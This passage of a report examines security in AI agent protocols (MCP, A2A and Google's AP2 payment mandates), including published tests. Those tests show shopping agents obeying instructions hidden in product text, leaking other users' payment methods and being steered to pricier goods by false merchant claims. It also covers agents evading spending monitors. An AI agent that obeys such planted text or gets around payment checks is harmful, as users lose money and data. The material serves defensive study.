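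*A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) explains how a shared protocol reduces programming work. Ten AI applications and 50 tools could need 500 separate connectors, but with MCP each application and each tool needs only one, for a total of 60. Downloads of MCP programming libraries had passed 400 million a month by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

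Since 120 brackets are too few, the purchasing agent uses A2A to request a quote from the supplier's agent. A2A is designed to hide how the other agent works, so the manufacturer can't see which tools the supplier's agent uses or what it does with the manufacturer's data. This lets the supplier keep its pricing rules secret, but the manufacturer can judge the agent only by its published description and its results.

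### Agent cards and task states

That description is called an agent card. The supplier writes its own card, which might give the agent's name, its web address, the login methods it accepts and a skill such as "quotes prices for metal parts". The purchasing agent reads the card, logs in and sends its request.

The supplier's agent can answer with a simple message or open a task. A task for the quote might go through these states:

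| State | What happens |
|---|---|
| Submitted | The supplier's agent has opened a task for the request |
| Working | It starts to prepare the quote |
| Input required | It asks whether the brackets should be painted |
| Working | It continues after the purchasing agent answers |
| Completed | It returns the quote |

A task can also end as failed, cancelled or rejected. If the supplier's agent needs a further login, it can pause the task in a state called "auth required". The purchasing agent can check the state from time to time, keep a connection open for updates, or give the supplier's agent an address to send them to.

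"Completed" is as easy to misread as "accepted" in an EDI functional acknowledgement. It means the supplier's agent has finished, but the price may be wrong, and perhaps nobody at the supplier approved it.

A2A reached version 1.0 in 2026, according to Tyk's *A2A protocol*. *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* describes the standard way this version provides to check a signature on an agent card. Older versions remain in use, so a client has to state its A2A version in every request. The Agentic AI Foundation, the part of the Linux Foundation that hosts MCP, warns that an agent will otherwise assume version 0.3. A client that can't use any of the connection types listed on an agent card should stop.

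### How MCP adopted OAuth

MCP's first release did not require authentication, because MCP began as a way to connect AI applications to tools on the same computer. This was riskier with remote servers, which strangers could reach. The second release, on 26 March 2025, adopted OAuth, a common standard that lets a program use someone's account without their password.

Suppose the manufacturer's inventory system is an online service with a remote MCP server. An OAuth login works like this:

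1. The MCP client sends a request. The server refuses it and points the client to an authorisation server, which handles logins.
2. The client opens that server's login page in the user's browser. The user logs in and approves a list of permissions, called scopes, such as reading stock levels.
3. The authorisation server sends the client a one-time code, which the client exchanges for an access token.
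4. The client attaches the token to every request, and the MCP server checks it each time.

If the agent later tries to place an order, the server should refuse and name the missing scope. The client can then ask the user to approve that scope.

Anyone who holds an access token can use it. The token is not a signature on the request, so the server's log can't prove to a third party that the manufacturer's agent placed an order.

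Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the client to specify which MCP server a token is for. The server must refuse tokens meant for other servers and must not pass on the tokens it receives. These rules date from June 2025 and help prevent confused deputies like Tymshare's compiler. An MCP server that also has its own access to other services still has to keep each user's permissions separate.

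The March 2025 release describes authorisation as optional and recommends OAuth for remote servers that support it (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The July 2026 release, the fifth, uses the same wording. Many of the OAuth rules are strict, but a server's operator can leave out the whole procedure and still comply with MCP.

### Required, optional and absent safeguards

The table compares MCP's July 2026 release with A2A version 1.0.

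| Safeguard | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Optional | The agent card sets the method, such as OAuth, an API key or certificates |
| Authorisation | Optional, with scopes to limit each token | Required for access to tasks, absent for access to shared conversations |
| Signatures | Absent | Optional on agent cards, absent from task messages |
| Acknowledgement | Required result or error for each request, none for one-way notices, and no signed receipts | Required reply or task state, and no signed receipts |
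| Errors | Required status codes for failed logins and missing permissions | Separate final states for failed and rejected tasks |
| Duplicates | No general protection | Optional check of message identifiers |
| Cancellation | A client can ask, but the server may not be able to stop | A client can ask, but the agent may not be able to stop |
| Records | Recommended | Absent |

People can also act as a safeguard by refusing tool calls. The MCP rules on tools recommend that a person always be able to do this, but they don't require it. A client can decide when to ask the user by checking labels that mark a tool as read-only or destructive. A blog post by Model Context Protocol (2026) gives the example of approving read-only tools automatically and asking before a destructive one runs. Because the server supplies these labels itself, the post suggests automatic approval only for servers that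 the client already trusts.

The July release also lets a tool request input before it finishes. If an order would cost 10,000 dollars, for example, the server can return a result marked "input required" and request confirmation. The client gets the answer and resends the original request with the answer attached. This allows confirmation once the cost is known, but a poorly designed client could let the model answer instead of the user.

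The lack of protection against duplicates matters most for tools that place orders or make payments. Suppose the purchasing agent calls a tool to order 500 brackets, and the connection breaks before the result arrives. The server may already have placed the order. Earlier versions of MCP could redeliver a lost reply, but Model Context Protocol (2026) lists this feature as removed. The client must send the request again under a new number, so the server can't use the request number to recognise the repeat and may order another 500 brackets.

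AS2 keeps the original Message-ID on a retry, so the receiver can recognize a duplicate. An MCP tool can get the same protection if its author requires a purchase order number and the server refuses to act on the same number twice.

The US National Security Agency noticed this gap before the July release. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* quotes the agency's guidance that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP". TinyFish adds that the new confirmation feature relies on sending a request twice, which makes it more important to handle repeats carefully.

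MCP's maintainers made the change because the old design tied a conversation to a session, which made it harder to spread work over many computers. According to their announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), any copy of a server can now handle any request, because each request carries the information needed to interpret it. For long jobs, an optional extension gives the client a reference to the job. If the connection fails after the reference arrives, the client can ask about the job without starting it again.

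The July release also marked MCP's logging feature for removal. That feature sends technical messages from a server to a client and was never an audit trail. The maintainers recommend OpenTelemetry, a common system for collecting software records, and have documented how to label requests so that records from different computers can be linked. These labels would help the manufacturer trace a mistaken order through several systems, but only if every company involved keeps records and shares them.

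### Weaknesses in A2A's rules

Lotfi and colleagues looked for harm that could occur under A2A even if every party met the protocol's requirements, followed the recommendations and used the optional safeguards. Any remaining weakness would then come from the specification and not from careless programming.

The researchers used AI models to turn version 1.0.0 of A2A into 929 short statements, then built a map of the protocol from those statements. The map has 37 states and 76 transitions between them. An AI model then searched it for sequences of permitted messages that broke one of A2A's security goals. The search produced 17 candidates, and an automated check rejected one. The researchers reviewed the other 16 and found 11 real weaknesses, four false alarms and one duplicate.

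One weakness of A2A is that it doesn't define who owns a shared conversation, which it calls a context. An agent can use a context to remember details from earlier tasks, such as the discount it offered the manufacturer last week. A2A requires permission to access a task, but without a rule on ownership, it doesn't stop another logged-in customer who knows the context's identifier from joining. Lotfi and colleagues propose that the agent record who created each context and refuse anyone the owner has not authorised.

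Another problem arises when agents delegate work to other agents. The manufacturer's agent may ask the supplier's agent for a delivered price, which may in turn ask a haulier's agent for the freight cost. Each agent authenticates only the one that contacts it directly. If the haulier's agent needs another login, the login request goes back to the manufacturer with no standard proof of where it began. The user may then approve access for a company they have never heard of. FIX has a similar problem with trading hubs.

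A third weakness is that nobody has to verify the skills on an agent card. A signature can show who published the card, but not whether the publisher can do the work. An agent that advertises tax advice could receive confidential accounts and return invented figures, and the task would still end as "completed". The researchers suggest that an outside body could sign a statement about a particular skill, but even that would not show that the agent did a particular job properly.

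The researchers checked these three findings with formal models, which a computer can search for sequences that break a rule. In each case the computer found such a sequence under the existing rules and none after the researchers added their proposed fix. This is good evidence of gaps in the specification, but not of how many real agents are vulnerable, because developers can add ownership checks that A2A doesn't require. The study also can't show how many weaknesses its search missed.

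Lotfi and colleagues reported the problems with contexts and passed-on identities to A2A's maintainers. The project's technical steering committee is working with them on changes to the specification.

Another finding is that a task can stay paused forever because A2A sets no time limit. The purchasing agent can set its own deadline, but when that deadline passes, it may not know whether the supplier's agent is still working.

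### Comparisons across protocols

Two other studies compared several protocols. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) tested MCP, A2A and three others against 11 principles, including that an agent can't pass on more permission than it has and that sensitive actions need the user's explicit consent. Zheng and Zhang wrote a formal model of each protocol and used a computer to search for ways to break each principle. Of the 55 combinations of protocol and principle, 33 failed.

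The total is not very informative by itself because Zheng and Zhang chose the principles, and a protocol can fail one that its designers never intended to meet. Their classification of failures is more useful. MCP requires servers to sanitize tool output, but Zheng and Zhang found that its reference software did not do so, which they call a failure to follow the standard. They classify A2A's lack of limits on how agents pass on permissions as a gap in the design.

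The rule about cleaning up output is also hard to satisfy, because prompt injection has no reliable fix yet. A server could use the best known methods and still pass on a harmful instruction.

Zheng and Zhang also ran 42 tests on working software. They reported that the tests confirmed some of the failures, but withheld the details until the developers had time to respond. Their formal models contained only two or three agents, so a principle that held in a model might still fail in a larger system.

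They modelled five ways of combining protocols and checked 21 security rules, of which 20 failed. In one pattern, misleading text returned by a tool affects what an agent asks another agent to do. In the bracket order, a supplier's entry in the inventory system could contain such text. The purchasing agent would read it through MCP and then send an A2A request that its user never wanted. Both protocols would carry their messages correctly, but neither has rules for the program that connects them.

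*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) relies on expert judgement to compare 12 weaknesses in MCP, A2A and two less common protocols, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP). The researchers, from a Canadian university institute and Mastercard, scored the likelihood and impact of each weakness from 1 to 3 and multiplied the two scores. They counted a result of 6 or 9 as high risk.

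MCP and Agora had high risk ratings at all three stages (setup, operation and updating). A2A's risks were mostly medium, partly because limited access tokens can contain the damage from a break-in. ANP did better on identity because it ties each agent's name to a cryptographic key. None of the four protocols had a low risk rating for every weakness.

The ratings don't predict how often attacks will succeed, since the researchers had few incidents to study. Some of the analysis is also out of date. It counts A2A's lack of signed agent cards as a weakness, but version 1.0 allows signatures. The criticism still applies to agents whose operators don't sign their cards.

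Anbiaee and colleagues also point out that MCP doesn't tie a tool's name to the company that provides it. If a bank's assistant connects to two servers that each offer a tool called `authorize_transaction`, the assistant may choose the wrong one. The bank can reduce this risk by limiting the assistant to approved servers and checking which server a payment request will go to.

### Weaknesses in deployed MCP servers

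A protocol can offer good safeguards that its users ignore. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, measured how often this happens. They used two search engines that list computers on the Internet and found 28,715 possible MCP servers. They sent each one an opening message and kept the 7,973 that answered like a working MCP server. They found one mistake in a random sample of 100 of these.

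| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

A company may leave a server open on purpose, for example to let anyone search its public product manuals. Most of the open servers the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations, but one that its owner had meant for internal use gave access to more than 5,000 customer records, including names, telephone numbers and addresses.

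Zhou and colleagues then tested 119 servers that used OAuth, and every one had at least one security flaw. They confirmed 325 flaws by hand, after rejecting 54 false alarms from their testing software. These were the most common:

- 114 servers let unknown programs register and choose any return address for login codes, so a code could go to a stranger.
- 81 did not properly enforce PKCE, a check that only the program that started a login can use the resulting code.
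- 72 did not show users where the login code would go.

The result doesn't mean every MCP server with OAuth is insecure. The researchers started with 1,118 servers that advertised automatic registration for new programs, because they could not test the others efficiently. They then removed duplicates and servers they could not test, including 316 with strict company access controls, which were probably among the better protected. The search engines may also have missed servers on private networks.

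Most of these flaws come from poor deployment, but the specification made some easier to introduce. In March 2025 it recommended automatic registration because thousands of different programs might connect to a server, and registering each by hand would take too long. Developers often added the feature without restricting who could register or which return addresses they could use.

MCP's maintainers had already begun to move away from automatic registration. They made a different method the preferred one in the November 2025 release, and marked automatic registration for eventual removal in the July 2026 release. Under the new method, a program's developer publishes a file on its own website with the program's name and permitted return addresses, and the authorisation server reads it from there. A thief can't change another company's file without breaking into its website, but can still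 publish one at a similar-looking address.

The July release also requires clients to check which authorisation server sent a login reply, if the reply identifies the server. Features marked for removal must keep working for at least 12 months, which gives developers time to update their software but also leaves the old registration method available.

Companies left optional safeguards unused long before AI agents existed. Many EDI users did not use the security features in X12 and EDIFACT, and AS2's protections are also optional. But those companies usually knew their partners and had contracts with them, whereas a remote MCP server without authentication may accept requests from anyone who finds it.

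An MCP client should give its name with each request, and an A2A agent puts its name on its card, but neither name proves identity, just as a CompID doesn't in FIX. Proof has to come from something an impostor can't easily copy, such as a private key or control of a website, and the other party must check it.

### Who can require security

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit for open software projects, hosts both protocols. Google transferred A2A to it in June 2025, and Anthropic transferred MCP in December 2025. A2A has a technical steering committee. MCP adopted a formal governance structure in its November 2025 release, according to Model Context Protocol (2025), and its maintainers decide on proposed changes in public.

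These bodies can change the specifications and the official programming libraries. MCP's maintainers also test whether those libraries follow the specification. Model Context Protocol reports that the official Ruby library passed all of its scored tests. But a company can use a library that passes every test and still leave authentication switched off.

Neither project requires users to submit anything like Swift's yearly attestation, and neither can disconnect an insecure server, because the traffic doesn't pass through a network the project runs. Requiring a safeguard that the specification now makes optional would still help, because library developers would have a reason to turn it on by default and customers could cite the requirement in contracts. But the change would not force owners of existing servers to update them.

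In May 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) published security guidance for organisations that use MCP. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) concludes that secure default settings will depend on careful programming, clearer specifications and better testing tools. Private companies don't have to follow the guidance.

Most of the parties that can insist on security are outside the two projects. An AI company can refuse to connect its agents to servers that lack authentication, and a manufacturer can require its suppliers to use signed agent cards. Payment protocols such as AP2 require more proof before a payment, including a signed record of what the user authorised. Regulators can also set rules for the firms they supervise, as the SEC did when it made brokers responsible for orders from customers' programs.

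## Payment protocols for AI agents since 2025: signed mandates

Online card payments are designed for a person who looks at a shop's checkout page and clicks "buy". If the bank is suspicious, it can ask the cardholder to type in a code or approve the payment on a phone. Neither the click nor the extra check works as a safeguard when the cardholder is asleep and has left an AI agent to buy something once the price drops. The shop can't tell whether the cardholder authorised this particular purchase or the agent misunderstood the request, and it isn't clear who should pay for a mistake.

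Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to deal with these problems, according to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. The protocol relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. The first version focused on purchases that the user approves on the spot, as Aviv, Gandh and colleagues explain in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026). Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added purchases that an agent makes while the user is away.

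### Five roles and two mandates

The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the work of a purchase among five roles:

- The shopping agent finds products, fills the cart and carries out the purchase.
- The merchant sells the goods and signs the contents and price of the cart.
- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment details and releases them for a particular purchase.
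- The merchant payment processor collects the money for the merchant.
- The trusted surface is the screen that shows the user the terms and obtains consent.

One company can fill several of these roles. AP2's designers assume that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. The trusted surface therefore must not use a language model, and whoever checks a mandate must do so with ordinary program code.

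A checkout mandate goes to the merchant and authorises the purchase. A payment mandate goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network, and authorises the payment. Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase that the agent has yet to find, and a closed mandate authorises one specific purchase. Users who are present approve the closed mandates directly. If they plan to be away, they approve open mandates, and the agent later signs the closed ones.

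Having two mandates also limits what each party learns. The price limit is in the payment mandate, so a merchant that doesn't process its own payments has no need to see it. This matters because a shop that knew a customer would pay up to $120 would have less reason to charge $100.

### Buying running shoes while the user is away

Suppose a user tells an agent on Tuesday to "buy running shoes under 120 dollars by Friday" and then leaves. Under AP2, the purchase could go like this:

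1. The agent finds four suitable pairs in the user's size at two shops. It drafts an open checkout mandate that lists the four products, the two shops and a quantity of one. It also drafts an open payment mandate with the price limit, the same two shops and Friday as the last payment date.
2. The trusted surface displays these terms, and the user approves them with a fingerprint. The signed mandates include the agent's public key, so that a thief who copies them can't use them without the agent's private key.
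3. On Thursday one shop cuts the price of a listed pair to 119 dollars. The agent puts the shoes in a cart, and the shop signs the checkout, which gives the item and the total.
4. The agent's software calculates a hash of the signed checkout, h = H(checkout), and puts h in both closed mandates. It adds to each closed mandate a hash that ties it to the open one, and signs both with the agent's key.
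5. The credential provider receives the open and closed payment mandates. It checks the signatures and the limits, then issues a payment token for this purchase.
6. The shop receives the token and the two checkout mandates. It checks that h matches its own checkout and that the goods are on the list. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the payment.
7. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt containing a hash of the closed mandate it answers.

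AP2 has no standard way to limit a purchase to "running shoes". It limits goods by a list of product identifiers, so the agent has to choose suitable shoes before the user leaves. If the agent leaves out the list, it can buy anything the two shops sell within the price limit. A shop that is unsure whether it can meet such a loose request can ask the user to come back and confirm.

The price limit is in cents, so "under 120 dollars" becomes a maximum of 11,999. But one example in AP2's documentation gives a maximum of 100.50, as if the unit were dollars. A program that read 11,999 as dollars would let the agent spend a hundred times the intended limit. Citigroup's mistaken basket also began with a number in the wrong unit.

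The receipts provide non-repudiation of receipt, as in AS2, and help to prevent duplicate purchases. If the agent tries one shop and hears nothing, it must not use the mandates at the other shop until a receipt shows that the first attempt failed. This rule binds the agent's own software. AP2 allows credential providers, card networks and processors to refuse overlapping purchases, but doesn't require them to. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) criticised AP2's first version for not requiring that each mandate work only once or only for the intended merchant. The hash of the signed checkout has largely fixed the problem with merchants, but a faulty agent might still buy a pair of shoes from each shop.

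### Which purchases the mandates can stop

The table shows what happens if the agent attempts a different purchase with the same mandates.

| Attempted purchase | Who should refuse it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Listed shoes at 140 dollars | Credential provider | The total is over the limit |
| Listed shoes from a third shop | Credential provider and shop | The shop is not on the list |
| Listed shoes on Saturday | Credential provider | The last payment date has passed |
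| Sandals, or two pairs of shoes | Shop | The item or quantity doesn't match |
| Badly made listed shoes at 119 dollars | Nobody | The purchase meets every limit |

The shop can't evade the price limit by skipping a check, because the credential provider checks the limit separately. The list of goods gives less protection because the shop itself checks it. The payment mandate contains only a hash of the checkout, so a credential provider can approve the payment without seeing what is in the cart. If a listed shop ignored the rules and sold the agent sandals for 119 dollars, it would probably get paid, and the mismatch would come to light only in a dispute.

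Companies can add new kinds of limit to AP2, such as a minimum customer rating. If a verifier doesn't recognise a limit, it must treat the purchase as failing the check. This is safe, but a new limit is useless until shops and wallets support it. A minimum rating also can't keep out bad products that have fake reviews.

### What the other payment protocols prove

AP2 restricts what an agent can do, while other protocols cover which agents to trust. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol deals with agent identity, according to *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026). Under this protocol, an agent signs its requests to a shop's website, and the shop checks the signature to tell a recognised agent from an unknown bot.

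Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google to be compatible with AP2. It provides proof of what the user authorised. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, describes it as a way for users to authorise and control what agents do. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) instead describes it as an audit record that helps to settle disputes afterwards but can't prevent a bad purchase.

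OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol standardises checkout. An agent can create, retrieve, update, complete or cancel a checkout session, according to *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026). *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) explains that the payment runs over the merchant's existing systems. A completed session shows that the agent and the shop agreed on an order, but it is weaker evidence of what the user wanted than a mandate the user signed.

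In the running shoe example, Visa's protocol could show the shop which agent was visiting, Mastercard's could record the 120-dollar limit, and OpenAI and Stripe's could carry the order, but none of them would show whether the shoes were of good quality.

### What a signature shows about the user's intent

AP2's documentation says the protocol provides "deterministic, non-repudiable proof of intent". But a judge can conclude from a signature that the user wanted the terms only by trusting the screen, the device and the program that wrote the terms.

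The user may have misread the screen, or the screen may not have matched the mandate. In AP2's example of a signing request, the text for the confirmation screen is separate from the mandates to be signed. If the text gave a limit of $120 and the mandate a limit of $210, the signature on the mandate would still be valid. AP2 makes the trusted surface responsible for displaying the terms correctly, but a shop that receives the mandate can't see what the user saw.

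A compromised device is worse, because a thief could copy the user's key or, as at Bybit, show the user a harmless transaction while the device signs a different one.

AP2 lets the company that provides the agent sign mandates with its own key instead of the user's, once its app has obtained the user's consent. The mandate is then the company's statement that the user agreed. A user who denies agreeing is disputing the records of a company that has an interest in the outcome.

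The most common difficulty may be that the agent drafts the mandate's terms. In an attack that Aviv and colleagues built, a user asks for a camera costing no more than 50 dollars. The merchant claims in its catalogue that the purchase may need up to 80 dollars of "headroom", and the agent drafts a mandate with a limit of 80 dollars and no restriction on who gets paid. The user sees the explanation and approves. The merchant then charges 80 dollars, which is within the mandate's limit, and all the signatures are valid. Aviv and colleagues recommend that ordinary code compare the draft with the limit the user stated, and that the screen show the exact maximum and warn the user if there is no list of permitted payees.

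Users also make mistakes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a buyer who authorises an agent to spend 20,000 dollars instead of the intended 10,000. The buyer corrects the limit in the company's system while the agent is still negotiating, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and closes the deal above the new limit. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, and that agents give users a way to manage active ones. A short expiry would have limited this mistake, but the buyer would still have needed a way to withdraw the old mandate.

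The signature is still good evidence of authorisation, since a shop can't invent the order or change the price afterwards, but it is weaker evidence of intent.

### Security tests of AP2

The earliest published attack test used version 0.1 with the user present. Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, built a shopping agent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model and asked it for basketball shoes. In ten normal trials, it made sensible recommendations. When the researchers hid an instruction in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials. In another ten trials, a dishonest user tried to obtain other customers' account data and succeeded twice. The study used only one shopping task and measured which product the agent ranked first, so it doesn't show how often such an attack would lead to a purchase.

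Louck and colleagues tested the unmodified sample software for version 0.2, using text from a malicious merchant. They measured three kinds of harm:

| Effect of the merchant's text | Success rate | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looks up another user's payment methods | 90% | 50 |
| The signed cart differs from what the shop displayed | 56% | 50 |
| The agent recommends a more expensive product | 73.3% | 90 |

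The researchers reworded the text of the first two attacks over three rounds to make it more effective, and the table gives the final results. The success rate for the payment lookup rose from 32 to 90 per cent. The figures therefore show what a persistent attacker can achieve against undefended sample software, not how often agents go wrong in ordinary shops.

The lookup attack works because the agent asks the wallet for payment methods before any mandate exists. A wallet could block the attack by refusing requests for the payment methods of anyone but the logged-in user. The researchers reported the weakness to Google, which accepted it as a moderate-severity bug and had not finished fixing it when they wrote.

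The attack on product choice is harder to stop because the text contains no instruction. It might claim that the cheaper shoes have been discontinued and that a more expensive pair replaces them. The attack worked on all 17 Google models in the test, at rates from 23.3 to 73.3 per cent. It succeeded 41.1 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and only 1.2 per cent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Claude often checked the claim with the merchant or refused to recommend the unfamiliar brand, so a model can learn to resist. But a shop or wallet cannot control which model the user's agent runs on.

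Google's consumer assistant rejected a claim of this kind in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat. When the assistant read the same claim on a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials, compared with none of 12 trials when the page left out the claim.

These tests used the sample agent for users who are present, which sets no limits in its mandates and relies on the user to check the cart. AP2's designers argue that limits will contain the damage when an agent goes wrong, so the researchers also tested two of AP2's limits on manipulated purchases from tests of 27 models. The list of permitted payees blocked all 634 payments to the wrong merchant, and a limit set at the requested price blocked all 534 inflated prices. The price limit allowed all 597 purchases with an unwanted extra item because the total had not changed. AP2's list of goods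 should block such extras, but the researchers did not test it.

Limits did less to protect the agent's choice between products. A tight price limit blocked all 567 purchases of a more expensive product, but a generous one would have allowed them. In the shoe example, if a false claim moved the agent from a listed pair at 90 dollars to another at 119, the purchase would pass every check.

Louck and colleagues propose that the agent ask for confirmation before it buys anything more expensive than the cheapest match, unless the user has set a budget. In their test, this rule flagged all 68 successful attacks. It also interrupted 16 of 24 legitimate purchases, and in all 16 the user had set no budget. The rule would not help with the $119 shoes, because that user did set a budget. It also can't detect a poor product that is the cheapest match.

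Aviv and colleagues looked more broadly, listing 48 threats to version 0.2 and rating eight as high risk. They demonstrated all eight on a system they built themselves. In one, a thief with a stolen card could claim to have passed a security check, because Google's sample code lets the shopping agent write a payment's fraud-risk information without a signature. Eight outside experts scored a sample of the threats, and their scores led to the same risk levels in 111 of 120 cases. This suggests the scoring method is consistent, but nobody yet knows how often such attacks would succeed against real shops.

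### Who pays for a wrong purchase

AP2 provides evidence that a card network can use to decide a dispute, but it doesn't assign liability. It also leaves others to set the dispute procedure and decide how long each party must keep its records. To verify the evidence, the network recalculates the hashes and checks that the mandates, the checkout and the receipts belong together.

If the user paid 140 dollars for the shoes, the records would show that the credential provider released the payment despite the limit. If the shop sent sandals, the checkout mandate would be evidence against the shop. If the shoes were badly made, the user would have a weaker case, because the mandate the user signed would show that the purchase was within the limits. The user could still return the shoes or complain that they were faulty, as with any other purchase.

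Banks can already reverse card payments through chargebacks. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), a bank can often do this when the user believes that an agent exceeded its authority, or when the seller doesn't honour the deal. The paper considers current practice robust against honest mistakes, but warns that a dishonest user could let an agent make a risky purchase and disown it if it turned out badly.

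A signed mandate makes that trick harder, but it also weakens an honest user's case when their agent was deceived. US law generally limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to 50 dollars. A purchase by an agent that the user deliberately gave the power to buy may not count as unauthorised, and a mandate would help the bank argue that it doesn't.

*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) reports that card-network rules now address purchases by agents, and notes that a dispute can depend on what the agent was shown. AP2's records include the final checkout but not the product pages the agent read. If an agent relied on a false claim about discontinued shoes, the user would need a copy of the page as evidence, but the merchant could already have changed the page.

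### The FIDO Alliance and real use in 2026

The FIDO Alliance, best known for passkeys, which replace passwords, announced on 28 April 2026 that it would develop standards for payments by agents, starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Google wrote in *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that one reason for the transfer was to keep AP2 independent of any one platform.

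Members from Visa and Mastercard chair the group that will write the payment specifications. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair a separate group on how agents prove their identity. All the companies behind the protocols compared here, except Stripe, therefore have a leading role, which improves the chance of a common standard. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* lists the lack of a consistent way to verify what a user wants as one of the problems to solve.

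AP2 has had little public use. Aviv and colleagues could not find a complete public deployment for their study in August 2026, and Google's samples use simulated payment companies. Agents buy things by other means. For example, OpenAI's Dots can check out through ChatGPT Wallet, but the user approves each purchase.

One large AI assistant scaled back purchases inside its chat in March 2026 and sent buyers to the merchant's checkout, according to *Get In, Decide, Prove*. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) also describes uptake of checkout through AI platforms as limited. It cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74 per cent would hand routine shopping tasks to an agent, but only about one in ten would let it complete a purchase on its own.

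## Which safety properties a protocol can enforce on autonomous agents

AP2's price limit works because the agent can get a payment token only through the credential provider, which checks the limit. If the agent also had the user's card number and a web browser, it could buy the 140-dollar shoes at an ordinary checkout despite the mandate.

A protocol can therefore enforce a rule only if a monitor can detect a breach before it happens and block it, as Schneider showed, and only if the agent cannot bypass the monitor. Goujon (2026) argues in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* that this requires a correct check on every path by which an agent can act, intact keys, and an executed action identical to the one that passed the check. Goujon, an architect at IBM, bases this on reasoning about a design and reports no measurements, but past failures fit it well. Knight Capital checked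 orders before they reached its faulty router but not afterwards, and the thieves who targeted Bangladesh Bank could send messages with the bank's own credentials.

### Identity, integrity and order

A protocol can require an agent to prove whom it acts for. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this with three linked tokens that extend OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related login standard. An ID token identifies the user. An agent-ID token identifies the agent and can list its abilities and limitations. The user signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two, sets out what the agent may do and can give an expiry time. A supplier's computer can check all three tokens before it accepts an order, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's own account of its authority.

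The link between an agent and a legally responsible person need not be public. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call this link identity binding and compare it to a car's licence plate. An intermediary could hold the owner's name and reveal it only when someone has a legal claim. Even so, South and colleagues warn that a login provider that handles every check could track a user's agents across services and build a profile of the user.

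Signatures can protect a message's content even when it passes through several agents. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) proposes signing each message as well as encrypting each connection. If the manufacturer's request reaches a haulier through the supplier's agent, the haulier can then check that the manufacturer wrote it. FIX users who trade through a hub usually can't do this, and A2A has no signatures on task messages.

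None of this shows that an agent still behaves as it did when the manufacturer approved it. Budzyn and colleagues describe an attack in which an operator offers a useful agent, waits until others trust it and then changes its behaviour in an update. A company that runs the software itself can approve one version and record its hash, but a customer who reaches the agent over the Internet can't see which version is answering.

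Sequence numbers and unique references, as in FIX and AS2, let a receiver put messages in order and refuse repeats, but they may not stop an agent from repeating a job in new messages. A field guide by theorydelta describes an automated agent that sent 12 duplicate apology emails in March 2026 because it had no lasting record that it had finished the job. Each run started afresh, so telling the agent not to do it again had no effect on the next run. Each email was a valid new message, but a record outside the model, with one reference for the whole job, would have let ordinary software block the second one.

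### Spending limits and permitted actions

Enforcing a spending limit requires a running total that stays correct when several agents spend at once. Suppose two of the manufacturer's agents share a $10,000 limit, and each asks to pay $6,000 at almost the same moment.

| Step | The bank checks the balance only | The bank reserves the money |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A asks to pay 6,000 | 10,000 is available, so the bank approves | The bank approves and sets aside 6,000 |
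| Agent B asks to pay 6,000 before A's payment goes out | 10,000 still appears available, so the bank approves | Only 4,000 is available, so the bank refuses |
| Total paid | 12,000 | 6,000 |

*Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol of the second kind. It issues a single-use credential only after reserving money against both a per-transaction limit and an overall limit. Each time someone relies on an agent's authority, the protocol also checks that authority against the same up-to-date company record that governs human staff. This would have helped the buyer in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* who corrected a mistaken limit while the agent was still negotiating, because the final check would have used the corrected limit.

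A spending total includes only what the party keeping it can see, so an agent with accounts at two banks needs a single limit that both banks check. Budzyn and colleagues recommend a budget for each job to stop an agent that gets stuck in an expensive loop, but note that too small a budget will interrupt legitimate work.

Permitted actions are harder to define than amounts. South and colleagues separate limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from limits on resources, such as a folder or a database. Nobody can easily write a task like that as a complete list of operations, whereas a computer can simply refuse to open a folder. They therefore recommend limiting resources first, and suggest the following procedure:

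1. The user writes an instruction in ordinary language, for example that the agent may use a project's folders but not its financial records.
2. A language model turns the instruction into a precise rule that names the folders.
3. The user checks the rule and corrects it if necessary.
4. Ordinary software enforces it.

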